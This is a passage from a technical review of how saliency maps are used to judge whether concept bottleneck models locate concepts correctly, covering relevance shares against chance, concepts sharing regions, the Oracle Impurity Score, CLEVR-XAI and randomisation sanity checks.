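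The baselines also change the comparison between datasets. The best DPP on the pet photographs is more than 20 times the best on the pneumothorax images, which makes the pneumothorax maps look like a complete failure. But the best model is at about one and a half times the even spread on all three datasets, so nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the outlines. (The highest COVID score comes from a model whose training hadn't converged. Without it, the best is still about one and a half times the even spread.)

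Rank accuracy on the pneumothorax images also looks better when compared with chance. The best scores, from two DenseNets with plain gradients, were 0.033, or 2.4 times the roughly 0.014 expected from an even spread. The best ratio on the pet photographs was about 1.5. Ratios tend to be higher for small regions, so this doesn't make the pneumothorax maps good, and about 97% of the most relevant pixels still lay outside the outlines. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on something other than the pneumothorax, but note that the tiny outlines could also lower the scores. The low scores alone aren't evidence for the first explanation, because chance would also produce low scores for regions this small.

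## When several concepts draw on the same region

A relevance share describes only one map. If an encoder uses the same pixels for every concept in an image, the concept whose region contains those pixels will have a high share, but that share alone does not show that the encoder also used them for the other concepts.

Furby and colleagues ran into this problem with their third set of playing-card images, which has class-level labels. It uses only 11 cards, and each poker hand always consists of the same three:

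| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | Two, Three and Four of Hearts |
| Three of a kind | Four of Clubs, Four of Diamonds, Four of Spades |
| Straight | Three of Hearts, Four of Clubs, Five of Diamonds |
| Flush | Four, Six and Nine of Diamonds |
| Pair | Five of Clubs, Five of Diamonds, Ten of Hearts |
| High card | Four of Spades, Five of Diamonds, Ten of Hearts |

The encoders predicted these cards almost perfectly. Furby reports a concept accuracy of 99.98% for independent and sequential training and 100% for joint training. Yet most of the positive shares were low, and only the Four of Clubs, the Four of Spades and the Five of Clubs had high ones.

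For the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades, the saliency maps matched the numbers, with positive relevance on the correct card. The Five of Clubs was less convincing because the maps for "Five of Diamonds" and "Ten of Hearts", which appear beside it in the pair, also had positive relevance on the Five of Clubs. Furby and colleagues therefore regard its share as inflated and do not count it as a success.

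The share for "Five of Clubs" depends only on that concept's map, so the other maps can't inflate it. Predicting the card from its own pixels is also what the paper's definition of semantically meaningful prediction requires. But the other maps suggest that the encoder may be using the card to recognise the whole hand. The Five of Clubs appears in every pair and in no other hand, so an encoder that does this would get the same high share as one that has learned the card itself.

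### Comparing the maps within an image

A table with a row for each concept explained and a column for each region makes this kind of sharing visible. Each entry is the percentage of the row's positive relevance that falls on the column's region. The positive shares are on the diagonal, in bold. Suppose an image shows cards A, B and C, and all three maps are the same:

| Map for | On card A | On card B | On card C |
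|---|---|---|---|
| A | **80%** | 10% | 10% |
| B | 80% | **10%** | 10% |
| C | 80% | 10% | **10%** |

The encoder relies on card A for everything. Card A's share is 80%, which is better than the typical share for random cards, so someone who saw only that number would conclude that the encoder had learned card A very well.

The average of the three shares is 33.3%, the same as for an even spread. This is true wherever a shared map puts its relevance. Let qⱼ be the fraction of the shared map's relevance on region j. These fractions add up to 1, and each concept's share is the fraction on its own region, so for n concepts

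average share = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n = 1/n

A single share can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but the average can exceed 1/n only if the maps differ. Encoders trained on random cards had average shares of about 75%, so a shared map can't explain their results.

The average has to include every concept in the image. Averaging over the 11 cards instead can give a different result, because some cards appear in more hands than others. Suppose an encoder puts all its relevance on one card in each hand, whichever concept it is predicting: the Two of Hearts in the straight flush, the Four of Clubs in three of a kind, the Three of Hearts in the straight, the Six of Diamonds in the flush, the Five of Clubs in the pair and the Four of Spades in the high card. The average share is 33% in every image. But if all hands are equally common, three cards have an average share of 100%, three 50%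 and five 0%, so the average over the 11 cards is 41%. A plot with one point per card would show six cards above the even spread.

The 1/n rule also requires regions that don't overlap and a denominator that counts only those regions. A shared map can average less than 1/n if the denominator includes the background, and more if the regions overlap. An average of 1/n doesn't prove that the maps are the same, since maps that each spread their relevance evenly, or put it on cards at random, would give the same result.

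We can check one concept by comparing the entries in its column. Card A's map puts 80% of its relevance on card A, but so do the other two maps, so the difference is zero. If each map put 75% on its own card and 12.5% on each of the others, the difference would be 62.5 points. This comparison makes sense only for concepts that should draw on different regions. "Grey wing" and "spotted wing" should both draw on the wing, so similar maps for them would not be a fault.

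### Why training does not separate cards that appear together

The Two of Hearts and the Four of Hearts appear only in the straight flush, so their labels match each other in every image. An encoder that predicts each concept from the correct card would have exactly the same training error if its two outputs were swapped, so that the value for "Two of Hearts" came from the Four and the value for "Four of Hearts" from the Two. The error would also be the same if both outputs used the Two. Training therefore doesn't favour the correct arrangement, and the validation images contain the same six hands, so the mistake doesn't lower concept accuracy there either.

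Furby and colleagues give essentially this explanation, although they include the Three of Hearts, which also appears in the straight, an error Furby corrects in his thesis. They contrast these cards with the Four of Clubs, which appears with two different pairs of cards, so the encoder has a better chance of learning which pixels belong to it.

But variety alone doesn't explain which cards scored well. The Five of Diamonds appears in three hands with five different companions, more than any other card, yet it wasn't among the high-scoring cards. The Five of Clubs was, even though it appears in only one hand.

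A better explanation is whether some other card guarantees that the concept is present. The Two and Four of Hearts guarantee each other, and either one guarantees the Three. The Six and Nine of Diamonds guarantee each other and the Four of Diamonds. The Five of Clubs guarantees the Ten of Hearts, and each guarantees the Five of Diamonds. No other card guarantees the Four of Clubs, the Four of Spades or the Five of Clubs, and these are the only three with high positive shares.

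Eleven cards are too few to establish a general rule, especially one fitted to the results afterwards, but this rule also accounts for the maps of the pair. A feature that detects the Five of Clubs is reliable evidence for all three cards in that hand, so learning it reduces the error on three concepts at once. The encoder still needs other evidence for the Ten of Hearts in a high-card hand, which has no Five of Clubs.

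If the explanation is right, a dataset designer should check how many combinations each concept appears in and also make sure that, for every pair of concepts, some images show either one without the other. Accurate labels are not enough by themselves, since the labels in this card variant were completely accurate and every labelled card was visible. Encoders can learn some concepts from class-level labels, as they did with the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades. Furby and colleagues nonetheless recommend instance-level labels, because they found that these made it much easier to get encoders to use the right features.

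### Shared regions in chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues found the same kind of sharing in chest X-rays. They made three class-level versions of CheXpert from the most common combinations of three, four and five findings, with 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images. In all three, the maps for the findings present in an image highlighted much the same area, whereas the instance-level encoders produced distinct maps.

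Even so, the class-level encoders had a higher positive share for "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues attribute this to the shared area. If an encoder predicts every finding from the pixels that show lung opacity, its positive share will be higher for that concept and lower for concepts outlined elsewhere. The instance-level encoders did better on "consolidation" and "atelectasis", among others.

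"Lung opacity" may also benefit from being a general term. When the outline for consolidation lies entirely inside the one for lung opacity, lung opacity's share of any map must be at least as large as consolidation's. The 1/n rule doesn't apply to such overlapping outlines, because a shared map that fell entirely inside the smaller one would give both findings a share of 100%.

Some of the difference in shares between the class-level and instance-level encoders may also come from poorer predictions, since Furby reports concept accuracies of only 56% to 65% for the class-level encoders, compared with about 75% for the instance-level ones. The similar maps are stronger evidence than the shares that the concepts draw on the same region.

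### The Oracle Impurity Score

Concepts can also become mixed up in the values an encoder produces, and we can test for this without a saliency map. The Oracle Impurity Score measures whether a concept's predicted value contains more or less information about the other concepts than its true label does.

The score measures how far apart two tables are. The first, the oracle matrix, records how well a small network can predict each concept's true label from the true label of every other concept, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The second, the purity matrix, records the same measure when the network starts from the encoder's predicted values instead. The score is 0 if the predicted values contain exactly as much information about other concepts as the labels do, and 1 if every predicted value reveals all the other concepts.

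Furby and colleagues calculated the score three times for each of their five training runs:

| Encoders trained on | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Poker cards | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random cards | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Class-level poker cards | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The class-level encoders have the highest score, which fits the evidence from their maps. For example, the predicted value for "Four of Clubs" was a good guide to whether the image contained the Six and Nine of Diamonds. Those cards never appear with the Four of Clubs, so its true label rules them out in some images, but it can't distinguish a flush from a pair. A predicted value can, because it may differ slightly between hands even when it is always close to 0.

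Furby and colleagues trained some encoders on random cards and others on poker cards, then tested both on poker cards, where some cards tend to appear together. The encoders trained on random cards could not have learned those correlations, and the score counts the missing information as impurity. Their slightly worse score may therefore reflect something desirable, since they don't encode which cards appear together.

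The score can also miss errors when concepts always appear together. The true label for "Two of Hearts" perfectly predicts the label for "Four of Hearts", so the score does not penalise an encoder whose values do the same. An encoder could recognise each hand as a whole and report its three cards with exact zeros and ones. It would score a perfect 0 even if the evidence for every card came from the wrong place, which only a test that uses the pixels could detect.

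### Bird concepts predicted from the head

Class-level labels cause the same difficulty for birds, on a larger scale, because any feature that identifies the species is enough to predict all 112 of its labels. Saralajew and colleagues found in their October 2026 audit of CUB models that this feature is often the head.

They used an encoder that scores each concept separately on image patches 33 pixels wide and keeps the highest score. The patch that produced this score is therefore known exactly, without any saliency method. They counted a hit when the distance from the patch to the marked body part was at most 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. Training used only the concept labels, not the locations of the parts.

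| Training labels | Hits for head concepts | Hits for body concepts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | 80% | 18% | 4.4 |
| Instance-level | 59% | 46% | 1.3 |

With class-level labels, the encoder located head concepts well and body concepts badly. Saralajew and colleagues report that it predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. The ratio of 4.4 doesn't show this by itself, because it compares hit rates, not where the misses fell. A table of concepts and regions would show it directly.

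Their occlusion test gives further evidence that concepts relied on the wrong parts. They blurred either the part that a concept describes, an unrelated part or a random area. On a scale from −1 to 1, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.44 when they blurred the right part, 0.28 for an unrelated part and 0.08 for a random area. Scores for concepts about the head fell by 0.76 when the head was blurred, but scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.14 when those parts were blurred.

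Training on instance-level labels made the hits much more balanced, even though those labels are noisy. But the hit rate was still low for small parts, at 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

These hit rates come from an encoder that processes only small patches. An ordinary encoder can combine evidence from the whole bird, so it may not favour the head in the same way. Within the same general design, replacing the patch-based encoder with a standard ResNet-50 raised concept accuracy from 90.4% to 95.8%. A simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the concept scores also rose, from 43% to 72%, so the wider view let much more information about the species into the concepts.

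Saralajew and colleagues also ran the occlusion test on a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a single value. Blurring the right part lowered the concept's value by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a person checking the concept values would have had little idea why.

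### Training on the regions

If concept labels alone can't separate the evidence for different concepts, one remedy is to supply their regions during training. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, do this with a model they call the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model, or EA-CBM. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and calculates a list of features F(p) for each cell p. Each concept has a list of weights w, called a filter, and a constant b:

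concept score = average of w · F(p) + b over all cells

Each cell's contribution to the score is therefore available as a map, without a separate saliency method.

The training includes three objectives that use the outlined regions:

- Region–filter matching averages the features inside a concept's region and rewards the model when they match that concept's filter better than the filters of other concepts. This is like comparing the entries in one column of the concept-by-region table.
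- Spatial grounding raises a concept's evidence inside its region and lowers it outside, which is like comparing the entries in one row.
- Matched perturbations blur the concept's region and reward the model if the score falls by more than it does when the blur covers a similar area elsewhere on the same object.

Once trained, the model needs only the image.

Yan and colleagues measured localisation with the Concept Trustworthiness Score, which is closer to the Pointing Game than to a relevance share. In an image 224 pixels wide, they placed a 90-pixel-wide window around the strongest point of a Grad-CAM map and counted a hit if the window touched the concept's region. For CUB, the window had to contain the marked point for the body part. The window covers 16% of the image, so the strongest point can be well outside a small region and still count as a hit.

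EA-CBM scored between 83.2% and 99.9% on six datasets. On each, it beat the best of twelve other bottleneck models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on CUB, where it scored 98.4% compared with 56.2%. Most of the other models had no regions to learn from, so the gains mainly show how useful the regions are. High scores are expected from a model trained to put its evidence in those regions.

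Removing all three region objectives from EA-CBM lowered its score by 35.1 to 80.6 points but hardly affected the accuracy of its concept predictions. On CUB the score fell to 17.8%, about what a randomly placed window would score. With outlined regions for only 200 of the 3,994 CUB training images, the model scored 81.7%.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the concept scores depended on the right regions. They removed each concept's region from the image and checked whether its score fell by more than it did when they removed a similar area elsewhere on the object. The CUB results show that a well-placed map and a score that depends on the right region can come apart:

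| Region objectives used | Trustworthiness score | Right region mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbations only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved the strongest point to the right part of the bird in almost every case. They barely changed how often removing that part had a larger effect than removing another area, probably because the features in a grid cell describe more than that cell. The network mixes information from across the image before it produces these features, so the ones over the beak may also encode the bird's species. Training with perturbations alone made the scores depend on the right part, but the strongest point usually stayed elsewhere.

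The separation was less complete on some other datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, matching and grounding raised the last figure from 76.1% to 90.8% without perturbations.

Outlining regions takes a lot of work, and other researchers have tried to improve localisation without outlines. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a map for each concept into the model and adds a penalty that is lowest when each location responds to a single concept. The penalty discourages concepts from sharing pixels but doesn't specify which pixels belong to which concept.

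They tested the model on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlined attributes such as horns and tails. About 44.6% of the area it highlighted was inside the right outline, compared with 39.3% for the best earlier model. It did slightly worse on ordinary intersection over union, which also penalises a map for missing part of the region, scoring 16.2% against 17.1%. SL-CBM also did poorly in the comparison by Yan and colleagues, scoring only 24.3% on CUB.

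*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets approximate regions from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP estimates how well each patch of an image fits each concept's description, and these estimates guide which patches the bottleneck model uses as evidence. On CUB, the most active area of the map included the right body part for 72.4% of concepts, compared with 65.3% and 53.8% for two earlier models that also learned without human concept labels.

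They then blacked out the part that each concept describes. On average, the concept's score fell to 79% of its original value in the new model, compared with 87% and 90% in the earlier models. The new model relied more on the right part than the earlier models did, but most of its score still didn't depend on that part.

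## How much of the score comes from the saliency method

A relevance share depends on both the model and the saliency method, and the number alone can't separate them. Suppose a model takes a fraction a of its evidence from the concept region. The saliency method distributes a fraction r of its relevance in proportion to that evidence and scatters the rest evenly over the image. If the region covers a fraction m of the image, then

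share = r × a + (1 − r) × m

Suppose the region covers 8% of the image and receives 40% of the relevance. This share could come from a perfect saliency method (r = 1) applied to a model that takes 40% of its evidence from the region, or from a method that places only 35% of its relevance correctly, applied to a model that takes all its evidence from the region (a = 1). The share alone therefore can't determine both r and a.

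Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that either the model or the saliency method works correctly. When they compare saliency methods, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Pointing Game, they assume that the model uses the right pixels and attribute a low score to the method. When they compare models, as Furby and colleagues did, they assume that the method is faithful and attribute a low score to the model. Either assumption can be reasonable, but it needs evidence other than the score.

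Furby and colleagues chose Guided Grad-CAM for chest X-rays because Grad-CAM's maps had overlapped well with radiologists' outlines. Choosing a method this way can make the argument circular. If its maps already tend to fall inside the outlines, a high share there is weaker evidence about the model.

### Grading saliency methods with CLEVR-XAI

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek compared saliency methods on a task designed to leave little doubt about which pixels matter. They generated 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, placed at random on a plain grey surface. The solids often partly hide one another. The network receives an image and a question, such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of, and chooses one of 28 answers.

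The software that draws each image also records which pixels belong to each object. For the 39,761 simple questions, the mask covers the one object the question is about. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or relative positions. The software builds each of these from a series of steps, such as "find the small things", and every step returns a value or a set of objects. Arras and colleagues used those sets to make several masks per question, from a narrow one containing only the objects that the question singles out to a broad one containing every object that any step returned.

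They assumed that the network used the masked object because the background is uniform and carries no information. The question also determines which object matters, so the network can't do well by always choosing the largest or most central one. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored the saliency methods only on correct answers.

Arras and colleagues checked the assumption with questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. Restricting the test to these questions changed the average scores of the three best methods by at most two percentage points. They concluded that the network relies on the target object whatever the question. This is reassuring, but it isn't fully independent evidence because it compares one set of saliency maps with another. Even a colour question can require the network to use other objects,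 for example to distinguish the only rubber ball in a scene from everything else.

The table gives the average scores for the simple questions. Large targets are those that cover more than 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

| Saliency method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 72% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 53% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 60% | 49% | 58% |
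| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 53% | 63% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58% | 52% | 68% |
| Plain gradients | 49% | 34% | 55% |
| Input×Gradient | 43% | 31% | 52% |
| Deconvolution | 18% | 21% | 37% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 17% | 55% |
| Even spread | 2.6% | 2.6% | over 6% |

Every row uses the same network, images and questions, so the difference between 9% and 85% can't come from the network. Someone grading the network by these scores could conclude from LRP that it nearly always used the right object, or from Grad-CAM that it hardly ever did.

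Grad-CAM scores low mostly because its resolution is coarse. The network's four convolutional layers each roughly halve the width of the image, together taking it from 128 pixels to 7 cells. Each cell therefore covers about 330 pixels, while the average small object covers 189. On large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy equals that of plain gradients.

The scoring also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Most methods scored highest on mass accuracy when Arras and colleagues squared the relevance values, which raises the score of any map whose strongest pixels are in the right place. If a region contains a tenth of the pixels, and each is three times as relevant as a pixel outside, the region's share is 25%, and squaring the values raises it to 50%. Grad-CAM was scored without squaring because its maps have a single non-negative value per pixel.

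Arras and colleagues also tried many settings for each method and reported the best. Integrated gradients scored 71% with the images' average colour as the baseline but only 27% with the usual black one. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least ten points lower with the settings its inventors recommend. These results show what each method can do after tuning against known masks, and someone studying a new model usually doesn't have such masks.

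The best version of LRP used α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer. This is surprising, since that rule gives nearly the same map for every output of an ordinary classifier. It probably works here because the network takes the question as input along with the image, so each question produces different activations. LRP can use those activations to locate the right object even if its map would be nearly the same for any other answer.

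Unlike the models tested on CLEVR-XAI, a concept encoder receives no question with the image. All its outputs for an image share the same activations, so the map for "Four of Clubs" can differ from the map for "Jack of Spades" only because LRP starts from a different output. A high score on CLEVR-XAI is therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish between concepts.

The scores also depend on the network. When Arras and colleagues kept only the answers the network gave a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. In one of their examples, the network wrongly called a yellow ball brown. All the methods gave the ball a score of 0.0, and the maps highlighted a brown cylinder instead. Since the methods usually differ so much, the network is a more likely cause of this shared result than the methods are.

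Later researchers adopted the paper's scores without its controlled images. Cedro and Chlebus, for example, used rank accuracy to compare models of different sizes on X-rays and pet photographs. The background in those images can carry information, so a low score may accurately reflect a model's use of the background.

### Grading concept models with three saliency methods

Alshami and colleagues worked in the other direction, using saliency maps to grade six concept models. Their score is the positive share with the whole image as the denominator. All the models use a ResNet-50 encoder, and the results are averages over three training runs. Besides the standard concept bottleneck model (CBM), they tested:

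- CEM, the concept embedding model that Saralajew and colleagues also tested
- MCBM, which adds noise to its concept values during training
- AR-CBM, which predicts concepts one after another
- SCBM-A and SCBM-G, two versions of a model that learns how concepts vary together.

They used CUB and two sets of photographs with outlined parts. PartImageNet has 40 parts of animals, vehicles and bottles, and their version of Pascal-Part has 89 parts, with one annotated object in each image. Concept accuracy was 95% to 99% throughout, except for MCBM, which scored 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. The positive shares were much lower:

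| Dataset and method | CBM | CEM | MCBM | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 28.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| CUB, Guided Grad-CAM | 65.2% | 67.6% | 52.5% | 64.6% | 68.4% | 66.3% |
| CUB, Input×Gradient | 21.9% | 28.8% | 29.3% | 27.1% | 29.3% | 25.8% |
| PartImageNet, Grad-CAM | 11.2% | 14.5% | 17.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| PartImageNet, Guided Grad-CAM | 19.7% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
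| PartImageNet, Input×Gradient | 11.4% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM | 6.4% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pascal-Part, Guided Grad-CAM | 8.2% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 9.9% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Pascal-Part, Input×Gradient | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 5.2% |

On CUB, the choice of saliency method affected the share more than the choice of model did. Changing from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM raised every model's share by 26 to 37 percentage points, while the best and worst models under the same method were at most 16 points apart.

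The methods also disagreed about which models were better. Alshami and colleagues ranked the six models by their shares under each method and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Methods compared | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.37 |
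| Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.26 |
| Average of the three | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the nine does. That one compares Grad-CAM with Guided Grad-CAM, which contains Grad-CAM as a component, so some agreement is expected. Rankings can differ widely between methods. On both CUB and Pascal-Part, MCBM came last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, but first or joint first with Input×Gradient.

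Part of this disagreement may be noise. On Pascal-Part, the six models' shares under Input×Gradient are all between 4.8% and 5.9%, so small differences between training runs could reorder them. Still, a paper that used only one of these methods could easily have ranked a different model first.

The size of the regions explains much of the difference between datasets. Alshami and colleagues list the average area of each part in the training images. Averaging these areas over the parts gives the approximate chance level, and dividing the six models' average share by it gives the ratio to chance:

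| Dataset | Average region | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 12.4% | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| PartImageNet | 7.3% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Pascal-Part | 5.4% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

These ratios are rough because the models received cropped images, where the regions may be somewhat larger or smaller. Even so, Input×Gradient on Pascal-Part did no better than an even spread, and Grad-CAM did only slightly better.

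The areas listed for CUB are for the whole bird. The dataset marks body parts only with points, so the CUB shares probably measure whether relevance falls on the bird, not whether the relevance for "leg colour" falls on the leg. The CUB scores would then be higher partly because the test is easier, and even a share of 68% would show little about whether a model had learned separate concepts.

Alshami and colleagues conclude that a model can have high concept accuracy but weak localisation, and that this isn't an artefact of a single saliency method. All three methods give low shares on the two part datasets. But Grad-CAM could hardly have given high shares on Pascal-Part even for a perfect model. Its maps for a ResNet-50 are 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the image, and about half of the 89 parts are smaller than that. A left eyebrow covers 0.09% of the image on average. If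 all the relevance were spread evenly over the one cell containing the eyebrow, the eyebrow's share would be only about 4%.

They also measured whether a concept's relevance falls on similar-looking areas in different images. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to describe the highlighted areas, and compared the descriptions on a scale where 100% means identical. The average similarity was 46% to 52% on CUB, 42% to 45% on PartImageNet and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part. From these scores, the relevance seems fairly consistent but too broad, covering the whole object or its surroundings instead of the part. This score doesn't require outlines, but it also depends on the saliency method.

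The choice of saliency method also affects a summary score called intervention risk, which is meant to indicate how far one can trust the result of correcting a model's concepts by hand. The score is the sum of one minus the positive share and two other measures of concept quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, calculating the share with Guided Grad-CAM instead of Grad-CAM would lower the score by 0.26 to 0.37 for every model, even though the models and the effects of correcting their concepts would stay the same.

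### Tests that randomise the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a way to test saliency methods without knowing which pixels a map should highlight, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took Inception v3, an image classifier, and replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage they redrew the saliency maps. If a map stays the same as the learned weights are replaced, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

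In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained smaller networks on images of digits and clothing until the networks had memorised the wrong labels. They then compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. When the weights were random, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

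This result matters because Furby and colleagues made their X-ray maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which also gave the highest shares in the comparison by Alshami and colleagues. If the method mostly draws edges, the share could be high whenever a bird is in focus and the background is blurred, regardless of what the model has learned about birds.

There are reasons to be cautious about the Guided Grad-CAM result. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The result is also odd because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, and the Grad-CAM map did change. Relevance in the product should therefore have moved from one area to another, even if the edges within each area stayed the same. A relevance share measures that kind of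 movement, so it might have changed more than the similarity scores did.

With the bug fixed, Sixt and colleagues still found that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. They ran the test on 200 photographs with several methods that, like LRP, replace the ordinary gradient with their own rules for passing relevance backwards. They class LRP-0 as a gradient method, so it isn't in this group. Of the methods in the group, only DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, was sensitive to the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass backwards, and when they removed this interaction, it failed the test too.

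They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the methods that failed scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This is the more important test for concept models because the encoder's outputs typically share every layer except the last, so a method that ignores the last layer will give every concept nearly the same map.

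The LRP composite used for the playing cards is less affected, because it uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. But it may not work as well on other networks. When Sixt and colleagues tested a similar composite on a ResNet-50, the maps still hardly depended on the later layers. That network has only one fully connected layer, which comes after a step that averages over the whole image, so little information about which areas matter for a given output reaches the convolutional layers.

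### What randomisation does to the two shares

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, how much the Input×Gradient and integrated gradients maps changed depended on whether they compared signed or absolute values. This bears directly on signed shares. They could still make out the shape of a bird after randomising several blocks, and the absolute values of the new maps were similar to those of the originals. But the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

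When black pixels have the value zero and the baseline is black, both methods tend to give bright pixels strong relevance and black pixels none, even if the gradients are random. A white digit on a black background would therefore receive all the positive and negative relevance from any network, trained or not, and both shares would be 100%.

If randomising a network preserves the size of each pixel's relevance but randomly makes it positive or negative with equal probability, the positive and negative shares should both approach the region's share of the absolute relevance. In the earlier example, card A receives +6 and −1 and the other two cards each receive +1 and −2, so card A has 7 of the 13 units of absolute relevance. If these totals come from many pixels that each have little relevance, card A's shares will move from 75% and 20% to about 54%.

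A positive share of 54% would still look good next to the 33% of an even spread, even though the network has lost what it learned. The gap between the positive and negative shares would fall from 55 points to nearly zero, so with these methods it may be better evidence of learning than the positive share alone. The gap would not help with Guided Grad-CAM, where the two shares are close even for a trained network.

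### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a saliency method can fail the tests because of the images used. If a picture contains one digit on a blank background, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture. The two networks' maps then look alike even if the saliency method is perfect.

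They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use to test it. To measure the effect of training on the map of a given image, one should therefore average over the tasks the image could belong to:

effect = Σ over tasks (map from the network trained on the task − map from a random network) × probability of the task given the image

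The original tests include only one ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the right evidence differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they joined two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The first photograph came from a group of five classes and determined the label, while the second came from another group and was irrelevant. After training, the maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation had positive values only on the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from a pretrained one that hadn't learned this task, covered both photographs.

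They conclude that guided backpropagation passes the randomisation tests when the task is suitable, and that these tests are too weak to choose between methods. Their evidence is example maps, without scores over many images, and they didn't test Guided Grad-CAM. But the maps show that guided backpropagation can reflect training.

This is compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer. Training on the paired photographs can change the earlier layers, which may stop responding to baboons. A map based on those layers will then avoid the baboon whichever output is being explained. A concept encoder's earlier layers have to respond to every card in the image, because each card is needed for some output, so guided backpropagation could avoid the background and still fail to separate one card from another.

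Arras and colleagues also disagree with the randomisation results. In their experiment, guided backpropagation did well and Grad-CAM did badly, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. Arras and colleagues argue that a network with random weights is too different from the one people want to explain. But the results don't necessarily conflict, because Grad-CAM can be sensitive to what a network has learned and still be too coarse to stay within a small object.

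Their response to Sixt and colleagues is less convincing. They suggest that LRP may lose information about the output only in very deep networks, and that theirs, with 12 layers, was not deep enough. But Sixt and colleagues found the same loss in a six-layer network, where two random starting points at the output led to nearly the same map. The question's influence on the activations seems to explain LRP's high score better.

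*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that saliency maps from methods such as guided backpropagation represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. If so, these maps could be informative to look at but unsuitable for relevance shares, because adding up their values only makes sense if they are scores.

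Researchers still use the randomisation test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image classifier change greatly when the classifier's weights are random. It measures the change with absolute correlations, which would miss a map whose signs had all flipped. Anyone who plans to report a negative share should keep the signs in this test.

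### Controls for a relevance share

A careful study would calculate the shares with several saliency methods that work in different ways. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM are a poor pair because they share a component. LRP-0 and Input×Gradient are worse, since in many networks they are the same calculation. The study should also fix each method's settings in advance and report them in full. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of saliency methods to choices that papers leave unstated, including the baseline for integrated gradients and the modified rules of guided backpropagation.

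If the methods all give one model higher shares than another, the difference is more likely to come from the models. This isn't proof, because several methods can share a bias towards bright or sharply outlined objects.

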